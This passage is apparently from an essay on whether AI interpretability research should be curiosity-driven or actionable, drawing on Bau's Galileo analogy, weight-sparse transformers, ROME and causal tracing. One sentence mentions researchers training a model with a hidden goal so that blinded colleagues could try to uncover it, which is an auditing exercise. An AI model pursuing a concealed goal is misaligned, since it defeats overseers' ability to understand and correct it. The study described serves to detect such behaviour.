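In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) argues for research without an immediate use, with Galileo's telescope as an example. The glassmakers of Murano were already making lenses for spectacles when Galileo ground their glass into telescope lenses in 1609. The Venetian senate valued the telescope for spotting distant ships, but Galileo pointed it at the sky, where he had no practical reason to look, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a comparable opportunity, since people can now study a second example of intelligence and inspect every calculation in it.

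*An ambitious vision for interpretability* gives a more practical reason to aim for a full understanding of neural networks. It would make it easier to find out what a network is doing when several explanations fit its behaviour. One approach is to train models that are easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, they could then isolate the small groups of neurons that performed the task, many of which matched natural concepts. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* concedes that there is "a long path" from this work to understanding its most powerful models. Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for those models.

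Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work essential to the field and don't want every study to lead to immediate action. One of their examples is the idea that MLPs act as a memory, which came with no proposed action but later inspired model editing. They also admit that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives, and that the success stories they cite are a small fraction of the literature.

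The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bau lists the paper that introduced ROME as an example of curiosity-driven science, and Orgad and colleagues list it as an example of actionable research. The two sides still disagree about how to tell whether research without an application is making progress. Google DeepMind's team compares basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark", but accepts that a milestone can be a test of understanding. In one such test, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to discover it.

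Galileo's work arguably met that standard. When a reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, Bau agreed and revised the essay to say more about the dispute over whether the Earth orbits the Sun, which observations could help to settle. A theory of how language models store facts can be tested in a similar way if it predicts the effect of an edit before anyone makes it. Causal tracing has a mixed record on such predictions. It failed to predict which layer to edit, but it pointed to the last part of a subject's name as the place where MLPs retrieve facts about the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits there.
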